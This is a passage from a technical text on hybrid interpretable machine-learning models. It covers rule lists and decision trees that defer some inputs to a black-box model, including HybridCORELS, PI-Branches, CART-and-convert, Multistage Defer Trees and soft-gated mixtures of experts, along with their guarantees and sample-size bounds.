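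For example, in a dataset of 1,000 records with a minimum size of 50, rule A matches 200 records and gets 20 wrong, rule B matches 60 and gets three wrong, and rule C matches ten and gets none wrong. C is too small to qualify, and B's mistake rate of 5% is lower than A's 10%, so the algorithm picks B first. It then removes B's 60 records and recalculates. If 40 of those records also matched A, including two that A got wrong, A's rate becomes 18 in 160, or 11.3%, and another rule may now be better.

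The minimum size excludes rules like C, which may be right only by chance. The setting s controls transparency directly. As long as large enough rules remain, the list's transparency on the training data reaches s and exceeds it by less than the coverage of the last rule.

#### The theorem

The guarantee compares the result with any other list that someone might have found. Let that benchmark list have k rules, cover a share c of the training records, and be wrong on a share b of the records it covers. Choose two numbers with 0 < α < β < 1, where this β has no connection with the penalty on deferral. Run the algorithm with ℓ = αc/k and s = (1 − β)c. Frost and colleagues prove that the resulting list has

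- at most k/α rules,
- coverage of at least (1 − β)c, and
- a mistake rate of at most b/(β − α).

With α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, these become 4k rules, half the coverage and four times the mistake rate. If some list of three rules covers 60% of the records with 5% mistakes, the algorithm will find one with at most 12 rules, at least 30% coverage and at most 20% mistakes. The settings depend only on k and c, so nobody has to find the benchmark list first, and the guarantee holds against the most accurate list with those values.

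An example with these numbers and 1,000 records shows how the proof works. The benchmark covers 600 records and gets 30 wrong. The algorithm accepts only rules that match at least 50 uncovered records, and it stops when it has covered 300. At any step before that, at least 300 of the benchmark's 600 records are uncovered. Any of the benchmark's three rules that match fewer than 50 of these records account for fewer than 150 in total. The other rules therefore cover at least 150, with at most 30 mistakes. Their average mistake rate is at most 20%, so at least one of them has a rate of 20% or less. The algorithm picks the acceptable rule with the lowest rate, so its choice is at least as good. This holds at every step, so the finished list has a mistake rate of at most 20%.

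The limit of 12 rules is also loose. Each rule adds at least 50 records and the algorithm stops at 300, so it uses at most six.

#### What the guarantee costs

The proof adds up the records and mistakes of the benchmark's rules, so these rules must not overlap. The second rule of a list becomes "not rule 1, and rule 2", the third becomes "not rule 1, not rule 2, and rule 3", and so on. The algorithm must be able to choose such combinations, which join up to k of the original rules. If the benchmark has three rules, a list of six combined rules could contain 18 of the original ones. There are about two million ways to choose three rules from 230, even before counting negations, so the search slows down as k grows. In their experiments, Frost and colleagues used rules with at most three conditions and tuned the settings by cross-validation instead of taking them from the theorem.

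The guarantee is also weak for anyone who needs high transparency. To keep at least 90% of the benchmark's coverage, β must be at most 0.1. The mistake rate could then be more than ten times the benchmark's, so if the benchmark's mistake rate is 10%, the guarantee does not rule out a list that is always wrong.

Another limit is that the algorithm doesn't use the black box's predictions when it picks rules. It may choose a rule that misclassifies 5% of the people it covers, even though the black box classifies them all correctly, over a rule that misclassifies 15% where the black box misclassifies 30%. HybridCORELS-Post compares each rule's mistakes with the black box's, and would prefer the second rule if both covered equally many people. The theorem bounds the rule list's mistakes, but not the gap between the whole hybrid and the best possible one. Frost and colleagues use the black box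 afterwards to decide how many of the rules to keep. They keep as many as they can while the hybrid's error on validation data stays within 0.5 percentage points of the black box's.

The method's guarantees also apply in the special case where every rule in the list has the same outcome. For example, a bank that has to explain only its refusals can use a list in which every rule's outcome is "refuse". The order of the rules then makes no difference, and each rule is a complete explanation by itself, so an applicant who matches the fourth rule needn't check the first three.

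#### Does the transparency hold on new data?

Both methods guarantee a minimum only on the training data. Frost and colleagues also calculate how many records are enough for the coverage and mistake rate on new cases to stay within ε of their training values. With probability at least 1 − δ, both do so if the training coverage is at least γ and the number of records is at least

(16k / ε²γ²) × ln(2|R| / δ),

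where |R| is the number of candidate rules. For three rules from a pool of 230, with coverage of at least one half, a margin of 5 percentage points and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 700,000 records. COMPAS has 6,150.

Most of that demand comes from the mistake rate, which is a ratio of two estimated quantities, and from generous rounding in the proof. Coverage alone is much easier to estimate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to be from the true average. Applied directly to the coverage of every three-rule list from the pool, it gives a margin of about 4 percentage points with 6,150 records. For one finished list, about 1,230 records not used in training give a similar margin.

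A user who needs 70% transparency on new cases can therefore train with a somewhat higher minimum and check the result on held-out records. Ferry and colleagues found that test transparency was very close to training transparency for HybridCORELS-Pre, the version of their method that trains the rules before the black box. This assumes that new cases come from the same population as the training data. If a hospital starts to admit older patients, the share who match its rules may change.

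### Trees that can defer

A decision tree with k leaves is equivalent to a list of k rules, one for each path from the root to a leaf, so the guarantee above also holds against trees. Schwartz and colleagues directly train trees in which each leaf predicts 0, predicts 1 or defers to the black box.

They propose three training methods. Only CART-and-convert can take a limit on deferral, while PI-Branches and PI-CART use a penalty.

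#### PI-Branches

PI-Branches is an exact search that extends Branches, an algorithm for finding optimal trees. It minimises the same penalised total as the rule-based methods, except that λ is the penalty for each leaf instead of each rule.

The only new element is how the loss of a leaf is calculated. The loss is the number of errors under the majority label if the leaf predicts, or the number of black-box errors plus β for each record if it defers. The search picks the option with the lower loss. Suppose a leaf holds 100 records, 70 of them with label 1, and the black box gets 15 wrong. Predicting 1 gives a loss of 30. With β = 0.1, deferring gives 15 + 10 = 25, so the leaf defers. With β = 0.2, deferring gives 15 + 20 = 35, so the leaf predicts.

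The search doesn't have to try every tree, because each further split adds at least λ to the total. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 training records, a split adds at least as much as ten errors. If a leaf adds no more than ten errors would, splitting it can't lower the total, even if the new leaves were perfect. This still holds with deferral, because the penalty for deferring is never negative.

PI-Branches needs yes-or-no features and a lot of memory. Of the 20 data sets tested, it ran out of memory on the two largest, with 8,124 and 10,459 records. It proved its trees optimal at every value of β on 13 of the other 18. Limiting the tree's depth also removes the strict guarantee. Even a tree proven optimal is optimal only for the penalised objective, so PI-Branches can miss the same hybrids as any other method that uses a penalty.

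#### CART-and-convert

CART, the standard method for growing trees, is fast because it chooses one split at a time, always the one that best separates the labels. CART-and-convert grows an ordinary tree this way, without using the black box, and then selects which leaves should defer to it.

With a limit on deferral, this decision is a knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag that holds a limited weight. Each leaf is an item. Its weight is its share of the records, its value is the number of errors that deferring would save, and the bag holds t. Take a tree with these four leaves and 1,000 training records:

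| Leaf | Records | Tree's errors | Black box's errors | Errors saved | Saved per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.01 |
| B | 300 | 80 | 32 | 48 | 0.16 |
| C | 200 | 60 | 24 | 36 | 0.18 |
| D | 100 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.05 |

The tree alone makes 175 errors. If at most 30% of records may go to the black box, the options include sending leaf B, which avoids 48 errors, or sending leaves C and D together, which avoids 41. Sending B is the best choice and reduces the total to 127 errors.

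A penalty can't produce this hybrid. With a penalty of β, a leaf defers whenever doing so saves more than β errors per record, so as β falls, C always defers before B. When β is between 0.16 and 0.18, only C defers and 139 errors remain. When β is slightly below 0.16, both defer, which sends half the records to the black box and exceeds the limit.

Knapsack problems can take a long time to solve, but a readable tree has few leaves, so standard software finds the exact answer. The step works on any finished tree, so analysts could also apply it to trees from PI-Branches or PI-CART.

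In practice the constraint improves accuracy only slightly on average. Schwartz and colleagues converted the same trees both ways on 13 data sets and compared test accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. The knapsack was better by 0.27 percentage points for trees of depth 2 and by 0.09 points for trees of depth 6. The gain is probably smaller for deeper trees because they have more and smaller leaves, so the levels that a penalty can reach lie closer together. For a user with a firm limit, however, the result at that limit matters more than the average.

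#### PI-CART

CART ignores the black box, so it may choose splits that suit prediction but not deferral. PI-CART also grows the tree step by step, but compares splits by a different measure.

One standard measure in CART is entropy, −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m), where m is the share of positive labels in a leaf. It is zero if all labels agree and highest if they are evenly mixed. PI-CART instead lets a leaf divide its probability among three options: predict 0, predict 1 and defer. The probability of deferring, p(defer), counts towards whichever label the black box gives. For a record with true label y, the loss is

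−ln(p(y) + p(defer)) + β × p(defer) if the black box is right, and

−ln p(y) + β × p(defer) if it is wrong.

The measure for a leaf is the lowest average loss that any division of probability achieves. Schwartz and colleagues derive a formula for it that uses only the number of records with each of the four combinations of true label and black-box label. PI-CART is therefore about as fast as CART.

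Deferral affects the measure only where the black box is informative enough. The share of positive records that it labels positive must exceed the share of negative records that it labels positive by more than β. The best division then gives some probability to deferring. Otherwise, the measure equals ordinary entropy.

Schwartz and colleagues built an artificial data set where this matters. One feature, z, has no relation to the label, but the black box is always right when z = 1 and guesses at random when z = 0. Splitting on z doesn't help CART, because the labels are equally mixed on both sides. It does help PI-CART, because the difference described above is about 0.5 for the whole population but 1 where z = 1 and about 0 where z = 0. A tree that splits on z can defer to the black box only when z = 1, where deferring helps. On this data set, PI-CART and PI-Branches clearly outperformed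 CART-and-convert.

### How much can a smarter tree gain?

On real data the three methods performed about equally well, with average scores within 0.6 percentage points of each other on 15 data sets. Schwartz and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the simplest method does so well. Let E* be the lowest error of any allowed tree that never defers, and E the error of the tree that CART grew, also without deferral. At any limit on deferral, the converted tree's error exceeds that of the best possible deferring tree by at most

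E(1 − 2E*) + δ + α.

δ measures how much worse the chosen set of deferring leaves is than the best set for that tree, and α measures how unevenly the black box's errors are spread. The theorem compares the trade-offs that a penalty can reach, including straight-line mixtures between them, so it doesn't apply to every individual hybrid that a constraint can find.

If CART finds a tree with the lowest possible error, then E = E*. The first term is then at most 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, which it reaches when both errors are 1/4. If the error of CART's tree is ε above the lowest possible, the first term is at most (1 + 2ε)²/8. With ε, δ and α all zero, no method of growing trees can beat conversion by more than 12.5 percentage points.

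For a best error of 0.1, the limit is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8 points. Two hypothetical trees, each wrong on 10% of people, reach this limit when paired with a perfect black box. The first tree is wrong on 10% of the people in every leaf. The second is always right for 80% of people and wrong half the time for the other 20%. Without deferral they are equally accurate, so CART could return either. If 20% of people go to the black box, the second tree can defer on everyone in its unreliable leaves and has no errors left. The first has no especially bad leaves to defer on, so its error falls only to 8%, which leaves a gap of 8 points. The gap can't be larger, because a leaf that predicts its majority label is wrong at most half the time, so the leaves containing a tree's errors must cover at least 20% of the population.

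However, 8 points is a weak limit for a tree with an error of 10%. The converted tree can keep its error at 10% by never deferring, and no tree can have an error below zero, so the gap can't exceed 10 points even without the theorem. The theorem lowers this limit by only 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2 points. The reduction is larger for less accurate trees. At an error of 25%, the theorem halves the limit from 25 points to 12.5.

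A black box whose error rate varies across the population can cancel even this improvement. Each allowed tree divides the population into leaves, and each leaf where the black box's error rate is above its average adds the excess, multiplied by the leaf's share of the population, to the tree's total. α is the highest total for any allowed tree. If a black box is wrong on 15% of one half of the population and 5% of the other, and some allowed tree separates the halves, α is at least 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points. For a best error of 0.1, the theorem's limit is then at least 10.5 points, which is above the limit of 10 points that holds anyway. On the artificial data set with the feature z, α is at least 12.5 points.

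The theorem therefore permits gaps far larger than the 0.6 points in the experiments, so it can't by itself explain why those gaps were so small. It does suggest that a more careful method might help when the black box is much better for some identifiable groups than for others. Schwartz and colleagues suggest estimating this unevenness from the data before choosing a method. CART can also fail for a reason unrelated to the black box. In the seven-record example, the label depends on whether two features are equal, and neither feature predicts it well alone. CART evaluates one split at a time, so it can miss such patterns. PI-Branches evaluates whole trees and did better than the other methods on two of the three artificial problems of this kind that Schwartz and colleagues tested.

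## What changes when the black box is trained after the rules?

Most of the methods so far fit the interpretable part to an already trained black box. Ferry and colleagues also propose the reverse order, Pre-Black-Box training, which they did not find in earlier work. The rules are learned first and determine which inputs get an interpretable prediction. The black box is then trained with extra weight on the remaining inputs. The COMPAS hybrid with three rules was built this way, with a random forest as its black box.

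### Choosing rules without a black box

HybridCORELS-Pre uses the same exact search and the same minimum transparency as HybridCORELS-Post. But it can't count the errors of a black box that doesn't exist yet, so it assumes the best case. The later black box will be right about every leftover record, except where records with identical features have different labels. The search minimises

(rules' errors on the records they match + unavoidable errors on the rest) / M + λ × number of rules + β × share of records left over.

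The first term is the lowest training error that a hybrid with these rules could have. As before, β is tiny and only breaks ties.

If the black box is assumed to be perfect, adding a rule can never reduce errors. Each rule also adds λ to the objective, which is more than it can remove through the β term. The search therefore adds rules only to reach the minimum transparency, and would return none if that minimum were zero. In Ferry and colleagues' experiments, transparency on the training data was very close to the required minimum.

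The published pseudo-code again checks the lower bound before it evaluates a prefix, so here it can discard a prefix that would improve the best total by less than λ. A λ of 0.01 is equivalent to ten errors per 1,000 records.

#### Which records the rules take

The best-case assumption affects which people get a rule. Suppose a list has to cover 200 more records to reach its minimum, and two rules are available:

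- Rule A matches 200 people with identical features, of whom 110 re-offended and 90 did not. It predicts re-offence and is wrong 90 times.
- Rule B matches 200 people with varied features and is wrong 30 times. No two of them have the same features and different outcomes.

HybridCORELS-Pre takes rule A, even though rule B has the lower error rate, 15% against 45%. No model can make fewer than 90 errors on rule A's group using these features, so a black box would make at least 90 there too. The assumed total for both groups is 90 + 0 = 90 errors if the list takes rule A, and 30 + 90 = 120 if it takes rule B. In practice, taking rule A is better only if the black box makes fewer than 30 errors on rule B's group, assuming it would make no more than the unavoidable 90 on rule A's.

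Ferry and colleagues also tested a variant that minimises the rules' own error rate without accounting for what is left to the black box. It would select rule B. They compared this variant with HybridCORELS-Pre on ACS Employment, a data set of 203,358 people in Texas in 2018, where the task is to predict who has a job. In two hybrids with about 80% transparency, the variant's black box was right for 60.4% of the people it received, compared with 71.9% for the black box in HybridCORELS-Pre. Overall accuracy was 71.7% for the variant and 73.7% for HybridCORELS-Pre. At very low and very high transparency, the two performed about equally well because one part of the hybrid makes nearly all the predictions.

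The difference depends on how many records share the same features. ACS Employment describes each person by only ten features, so many people have identical records. With precise measurements, such as exact blood pressure, few records would be identical, so there would be almost no unavoidable errors and the two versions would tend to choose similar rules.

### Weighting the leftover inputs

Once the rules are final, the black box needs to predict well only on the inputs they don't cover. Training it on those inputs alone leaves it with few examples when transparency is high. With 80% of the COMPAS records for training and a transparency of 95%, about 246 people would remain, and a random forest could easily fit chance patterns in so small a group. The records of the other 4,674 people are still useful. For example, how prior crimes relate to re-offending at age 31 probably helps predict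 re-offending at age 29.

Ferry and colleagues therefore train the black box on all the records but weight them differently. A record that the rules cover has weight 1, and a leftover record has weight e^α, where α is what they call the specialisation coefficient. Every weight is then divided by the sum of the weights. At α = 0 all records count equally. At α = 1 an error on a leftover record counts e, or about 2.72, times as much as an error on a covered one, and at α = 2 it counts about 7.39 times as much. The COMPAS hybrid used α = 1, so when its forest was trained, an error about someone like Kevin, whom no rule covers, counted about 2.72 times as much as an error about someone like Maria, whose prediction comes from the third rule.

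The effect of a given α depends on how many records are left over. This table gives the leftover records' share of the total training weight:

| Transparency | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 89% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| 75% | 25% | 48% | 71% | 98% |
| 85% | 15% | 32% | 57% | 96% |
| 95% | 5% | 13% | 28% | 89% |

At α = 10 the share is above 99.9% in every row, so training is almost the same as using the leftover records alone.

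#### The α experiment

Ferry and colleagues tested how much specialisation helps by training hybrids on COMPAS, Adult and ACS Employment at minimum transparencies of 25%, 50%, 75%, 85% and 95%. After choosing the rules, they retrained three kinds of black box (AdaBoost, gradient boosting and a random forest) with values of α from 0 to 10. They repeated this on five random 80/20 train-test splits and measured the black box's accuracy on the inputs it would receive.

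Training accuracy on the inputs left to the black box rose with α. Test accuracy usually rose too, provided α was moderate. For AdaBoost, α = 2 improved test accuracy over no specialisation most often, in 93.33% of the experiments. Across all three kinds of black box, values of 1 and 2 did best. At 25% transparency the gains were modest, because the leftover inputs already make up most of the data. On the Adult dataset at 95% transparency, strong specialisation led to overfitting.

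The largest gain for AdaBoost was 2.27 percentage points, on ACS Employment at 95% transparency. But the black box handles only about 5% of people at that level, so the accuracy of the whole hybrid rises by about 0.11 points. The experiment had no separate validation data, so the gain at the best α is somewhat optimistic. Ferry and colleagues fixed α at 1 in their later comparison with other methods.

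When Heile and colleagues compared HybridCORELS-Pre with their own method, they did not use the range of α that worked best. They tried only α = 0, 5 and 10, which meant either no specialisation or very strong specialisation.

### What the rules can no longer correct

In Post-Black-Box training, the search can use the black box's errors to decide which inputs to give to a rule. In Pre-Black-Box training, the rules are fixed before those errors can be measured. Suppose a rule gets 15 of 100 people wrong and the black box, once trained, gets 30 of the same 100 wrong. HybridCORELS-Post would count the rule as a gain of 15 correct predictions. HybridCORELS-Pre assumes that a black box could get all 100 right, so it counts the rule as a loss of 15 and uses it only if it needs the coverage.

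How much this matters depends on how closely the black box fits its training data. If a forest reproduces every training label except the unavoidable conflicts, its training errors are exactly those that HybridCORELS-Pre assumes. The two objectives are then identical, so both methods choose the same rules for a given minimum transparency. Being able to correct the black box's mistakes therefore helps little when it overfits badly, because few of those mistakes appear in the training data. It helps more when the black box makes many training errors, for example because it is heavily regularised.

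Training the black box after the rules also has practical drawbacks. A hospital that only buys predictions from a vendor can't use Pre-Black-Box training, because it would have to train the black box itself, with weights. Many standard programs accept weights, so the method still works with many kinds of black box, but each new set of rules needs a new black box. For each data set and split in their main comparison, Ferry and colleagues tuned three black boxes, one of each kind, for the Post-Black-Box methods. For HybridCORELS-Pre they tuned 36, because they needed one of each kind at each of 12 transparency levels.

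### Alternating between trees and a black box

Heile and colleagues combine the two orders. Their Multistage Defer Trees are a sequence of small decision trees in which each leaf either predicts a label or defers. Each tree defers to the next, and the last defers to a fallback model, usually a black box.

The training of one tree T minimises

τ × (number of leaves − 1) + Σ wᵢ × (1 if the prediction for record i is wrong + η if T defers on it).

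The sum runs over all training records, wᵢ is the weight of record i, and a deferred record counts as wrong if the fallback gets it wrong. Because this is a sum, not an average, the penalties are in units of errors. With τ = 5 and all weights equal to 1, a split has to save more than five errors or the equivalent in deferral penalties. For the full sequence, τ applies to the splits in all the trees, and η applies only to records that reach the fallback.

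#### Why a second tree can help

Letting the first tree grow would not help, because an optimal tree defers at a leaf only when no subtree there would lower the total. Suppose τ = 5, η = 0.1, and one leaf defers on 200 records. Its deferral penalty is 20, the same as the penalty for four splits. If a subtree with fewer than four splits could match the black box's accuracy on those records, it would lower the total, so an optimal tree would already contain it.

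A second tree can still help, because all the deferring leaves share it. Suppose the first tree has three such leaves, and in each of them a split on prior crimes would save the equivalent of three errors. Adding the split to the first tree means adding it three times, which saves nine but adds a penalty of 15. In a second tree, one split serves all three groups, so it saves the same nine with a penalty of only five.

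#### How training proceeds

1. Give every record a weight of 1 and train a fallback model, for example with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.
2. Train a tree that can defer to this fallback.
3. Find the records that every tree so far has deferred. If the new tree hasn't reduced their number, discard it and stop.
4. Give those records a weight of 1 and lower weights to the rest, then train a new fallback with the new weights.
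5. Train the next tree against the new fallback and return to step 3.

Training also stops when no records remain or the sequence reaches its maximum length, which was six trees in the experiments. Each round fits a tree around an existing black box, as in Post-Black-Box training, and then retrains the black box for the records the tree does not handle, as in Pre-Black-Box training. To build each tree, a fast search tries every possible split, completes each side with a simple greedy method, and keeps the split with the lowest total. The search does not prove that the resulting tree is optimal.

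If the lower weights were zero and the fallback never changed, each new tree that did better on its records than deferring them all would reduce the objective for the whole sequence. But Heile and colleagues warn that trees tend to defer where the black box has overfitted, so later stages also need evidence from other records.

#### Weights that fall with distance

The weight of a record that some tree has already answered is

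(1 − μ) × (1 + distance)^(−γ).

The distance is the smallest total change to the record's features that would make the trees defer on it. To put features on a common scale, the method measures changes in ranks. If the trees defer on everyone under 24, and 30% of the data lies between 24 and a person's age, that person's distance is 0.3. A category that rules out deferral, such as the wrong type of employment, adds 0.5.

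With μ = 0.2 and γ = 4, the person at distance 0.3 has a weight of 0.8 × 1.3⁻⁴ = 0.28, and someone at distance 0.75 has a weight of 0.085. People close to the deferred region therefore influence the next tree and fallback much more than people far from it, although the new models will make predictions for neither group.

With γ = 0, distance has no effect and every answered record has a weight of 1 − μ. For the fallback, this weighting is the same as Ferry and colleagues' scheme with e^(−α) = 1 − μ, so μ = 0.63 corresponds to α = 1. With μ = 1, the fallback trains only on the deferred records.

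#### Does retraining the fallback help?

Heile and colleagues compared the retrained final fallback with the original XGBoost model on the test records that reached the fallback. Across ten data sets, the retrained model's accuracy ranged from 1.7 percentage points lower to 0.4 points higher, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. These results are less encouraging than those of the α experiment, possibly because that experiment used black boxes with default or fixed settings, while Heile and colleagues tuned XGBoost on each data set. A well-tuned model may already fit the difficult region, so giving that region extra weight improves accuracy little.

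Retraining made some fallbacks simpler. On a data set of phishing websites, a deferred case passed through an average of 4,071 splits in the original XGBoost model and 2,611 in the retrained one, which is still far more than a person could follow. On the Adult data set, the average barely changed, from 5,516 to 5,514.

The alternation also leaves a mismatch, because the first tree learns to defer to the first fallback but in the finished model defers to the second tree. Heile and colleagues tried to fix this with backfitting, which retrains each tree against the models that now follow it. Backfitting clearly improved results on some data sets, including one of finished tic-tac-toe games, but made them worse on several others, so they leave it optional.

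#### Reading the result as a rule list

A sequence of trees, like a single tree, is equivalent to a rule list with one rule for each leaf that predicts a label. The rules follow the order of the trees. A published model for phishing websites has nine rules, five from the first of its three trees and two from each of the others.

No rule has more conditions than the depth of its tree. A rule for a majority vote of many trees can be longer, because it may have to determine the outcome of at least half of them. Its length can therefore grow with the number of trees.

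Merging the sequence into one tree makes it larger. For example, three trees that each have three leaves that predict and two that defer give 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 rules as a list. In a merged tree, each deferring leaf needs its own copy of the next tree, so there are two copies of the second tree, four of the third and eight leaves that go to the fallback. The merged tree has 3 + 6 + 12 + 8 = 29 leaves before any pruning.

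The user controls transparency through the penalty η, so transparency can jump, as it can with other penalty methods. On a customer churn data set, with one setting of τ, raising η from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the deferral rate from 100% to 14%.

### Training both parts together

Both orders make one part of the hybrid adapt to the other. In Post-Black-Box training, the black box also learns from inputs it will never have to answer. In Pre-Black-Box training, the choice of rules depends on an assumption about a black box that hasn't been trained yet. Joint training would let the split and both models change together. Ferry and colleagues expect it could in theory perform best, but they leave an exact method as an open problem, mainly because it would have to represent both parts in a single framework. Such a method would also be tied to a particular kind of black box.

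One obstacle is the number of possible rule lists, which runs to trillions even for COMPAS. Different lists can leave different groups to the black box, so comparing two lists exactly would require finding the best black box for each group. HybridCORELS-Pre avoids this by assuming that the black box makes only unavoidable errors.

That assumption is true on the training records if the black box is flexible enough to fit any consistent data. HybridCORELS-Pre's rules and such a black box would then already be an exact joint optimum for its objective, but that wouldn't show that the hybrid predicts well on new records. A more useful joint method would have to limit how closely the black box can fit the training data, or estimate the black box's error on new records for each candidate split.

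### Soft gates

A practical alternative is to give up exactness and train by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a model's numerical settings to reduce its errors. This doesn't work directly with an ordinary gate, which places each input either inside Ω or outside it. A tiny change to the gate usually moves no input across the border, so the errors stay the same and provide no information about how to adjust the gate. A soft gate assigns each model a probability, which can change gradually.

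Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, train a soft gate together with several simple models, or experts. The experts are linear models or soft decision trees, whose splits send an input partly down each branch. In use, the gate picks the single most probable expert, which makes the whole prediction. For a numerical outcome y, the main part of the training loss is

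−log Σ aᵢ × exp(−(y − fᵢ)² / 2) / √(2π),

where aᵢ is the gate's probability for expert i and fᵢ is that expert's prediction. Suppose two experts each have a probability of 0.5 and miss the true value by 1 and 2. Their terms in the sum are in the ratio 0.61 to 0.14, so the first expert accounts for 82% of it. Training on this input pushes the gate's probability for that expert from 0.5 towards 0.82. It also scales each expert's correction by its share of the sum, so over time the experts specialise in different inputs.

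Without added penalties, the gate may send every input to whichever expert improves first. Ismail and colleagues penalize experts that the gate hardly uses and experts whose predictions are too similar. After training the gate and experts together, they freeze the experts and train the gate alone. On sales data from Rossmann stores, leaving out this step raised the error of a version with a neural-network gate from 671 to 760. The error of the full version varied by about 94 between runs, so this is weak evidence that the step helps.

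#### Adding a black box

In the version of this method that includes a black box, the gates and the simple experts learn together, but the black box, a neural network, is already trained. A first gate chooses between the network and the group of experts, and a second gate chooses among the experts. Ismail and colleagues use two gates because a single gate would tend to choose the network, which is accurate from the start, over experts that have barely begun to learn.

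Penalizing the average probability the gate gives the network encourages transparency, but this average can differ from the deferral rate. If the gate gives the network a probability of 0.4 for every input, the simple experts still make every prediction, whereas at 0.6 the network makes them all. Users therefore have to try several penalties and count how many inputs each one sends to the network.

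On the Rossmann data, one such hybrid sent 43% of cases to soft trees and had an error of 452, against 458 for a neural network alone, but its gates were also neural networks. The effect of an opaque gate is clearer in the versions whose experts include no black box. A single linear model had an error of 1,499. Using twenty linear models reduced the error to 1,299 with a linear gate and to 671 with a neural-network gate. Much of the improvement therefore came from a gate that nobody can interpret, which is the danger that Pisztora and Li described in joint learning.

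*A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) combines different kinds of readable model using a soft gate. The gate can put most of the weight on one kind where that is enough, and it spreads the weight over several elsewhere. A prediction may depend on several models at once, which is harder to follow than one rule and falls outside the definition of a hybrid used here.

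The tree in a hybrid can also be trained with gradients, as Li and colleagues did in *Interpret When Possible* (2026) for the hybrid with the very large tree that Heile and colleagues describe. That hybrid uses the black box for inputs near the tree's decision boundary, where a small change in the input could change the tree's prediction. Being near the boundary suggests that the tree may be wrong, but not that the black box is more likely to be right. Multistage Defer Trees instead compare the two models' errors, at least on the training records.

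## Why might sending inputs to a simple model reduce overfitting?

Rules can help even when the black box makes no training mistakes for them to correct, because a simple model has fewer ways to fit chance patterns. Ferry and colleagues base their argument for an optimal level of transparency on this effect, which is easiest to see by counting the functions each model can represent.

### How the number of functions affects overfitting

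A function with a true error of 10% has about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 records in a random sample right. In a hypothesis class with 1,000 such functions, about five will fit all 50 records on average, and the sample alone isn't enough to distinguish them from a perfect function. A larger class therefore needs more records to rule out its bad functions.

The exact number is simplest to derive in the realizable case, where some function in the class H makes no errors on the whole population. The learner draws M records and picks any function that gets all of them right. A function is called bad if its true error is above ε.

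1. A bad function gets one random record right with a probability below 1 − ε. It gets M independent records right with a probability below (1 − ε)^M, which is at most e^(−εM).
2. The class has at most |H| bad functions. The chance that at least one of them fits the whole sample is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H|e^(−εM).
3. This is at most δ if M ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

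With that many records, the learner's true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Ferry and colleagues take the inequality in step 2 from a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David and, in their Theorem 1, apply it separately to each part of a hybrid.

The number of records needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. At ε = 0.05, doubling the number of functions adds ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 records. A model with 36 free yes-or-no choices has 2^36 possible functions, so each choice adds about 14 records.

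### A grid of 36 squares

Ferry and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 36 squares. A function gives each square one of two colours, which stand for the two labels. Their black box can colour every square separately. Their simple part must give each of four 2×2 blocks in the middle of the grid a single colour.

The following variant makes it easier to study the choice of region. It divides the whole grid into nine 2×2 blocks and fixes any four of them in advance as Ω. The simple part gives each of these four blocks one colour, and the black box colours the other 20 squares freely. That leaves 20 + 4 = 24 choices instead of 36, the same number as in the original example. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound gives

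- (36 ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.05, or 559 records, for the black box alone, and
- (24 ln 2 + ln 20) / 0.05, or 393 records, for the hybrid.

This calculation counts distinct colourings rather than pairs of models, because the black box's colours inside Ω never affect a prediction. Two hybrids that differ only in those colours are the same function. Counting every pairing of a black box with a simple part would give 2^40 pairs and a requirement of 615 records, more than for the black box alone.

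The hybrid needs fewer records because one record from anywhere in a block is enough to colour all four of its squares, provided they have the same colour. If all squares are equally common, a sample of 36 records has a 36% chance of missing any given square, and the black box's prediction for a missed square is a guess. The same sample has only a 1.4% chance of missing all four squares in a given block. Assuming that the squares in each block have the same colour is a strong condition, since only one in 4,096 of the possible colourings has a single colour in each of the four chosen blocks.

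### The price of choosing the region

In practice nobody knows in advance where a simple model will do, so the learner has to find the region from the same data. There are 126 ways to choose four blocks out of nine, so the class has at most 126 × 2^24 functions, which adds ln 126 to the numerator of the bound. The number of records required rises from 393 to 490, so choosing the region cancels more than half of the saving.

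The figure of 490 is slightly too high, because a colouring with five or more one-colour blocks fits several choices of region and is counted once for each. Counting each colouring only once gives about 1.25 billion functions and lowers the requirement to 479.

The saving disappears if the learner may also choose an empty region, because every colouring that the black box can produce is then available again. The class has 2^36 functions, and the number of training examples required returns to 559. The class shrinks only when the learner must use a simple model rather than merely having the option. A minimum transparency, like the one in HybridCORELS, imposes this requirement.

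This table shows how the requirement changes with the number of one-colour blocks. Transparency assumes that all squares are equally common.

| One-colour blocks required | Transparency | Records needed if the blocks are fixed in advance | Records needed if the learner chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 559 | 559 |
| 2 | 22% | 476 | 548 |
| 4 | 44% | 393 | 490 |
| 6 | 67% | 310 | 399 |
| 8 | 89% | 227 | 271 |
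| 9 | 100% | 185 | 185 |

At low transparency, having to choose the region cancels most of the saving. Two one-colour blocks save 83 records if someone fixes them in advance, but only 11 if the learner has to find them.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for real rules. A list of three rules from the COMPAS pool determines both the region and the labels inside it, and there are about 96 million such lists. At ε = 0.05, they increase the number of records required by at most 368. To offset that increase, the rules have to remove at least 27 free yes-or-no choices from the black box. A forest that can label every combination of features separately makes one choice for each combination in Ω, so a broad rule could easily remove enough choices, but a narrow rule that covers a dozen combinations could not. These numbers are only illustrative, since no model is perfect on COMPAS.

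#### A preference instead of a requirement

Penalizing deferral to the black box favors transparent hybrids but still allows the pure black box to be chosen. The generalization bound can be somewhat tighter because of this preference.

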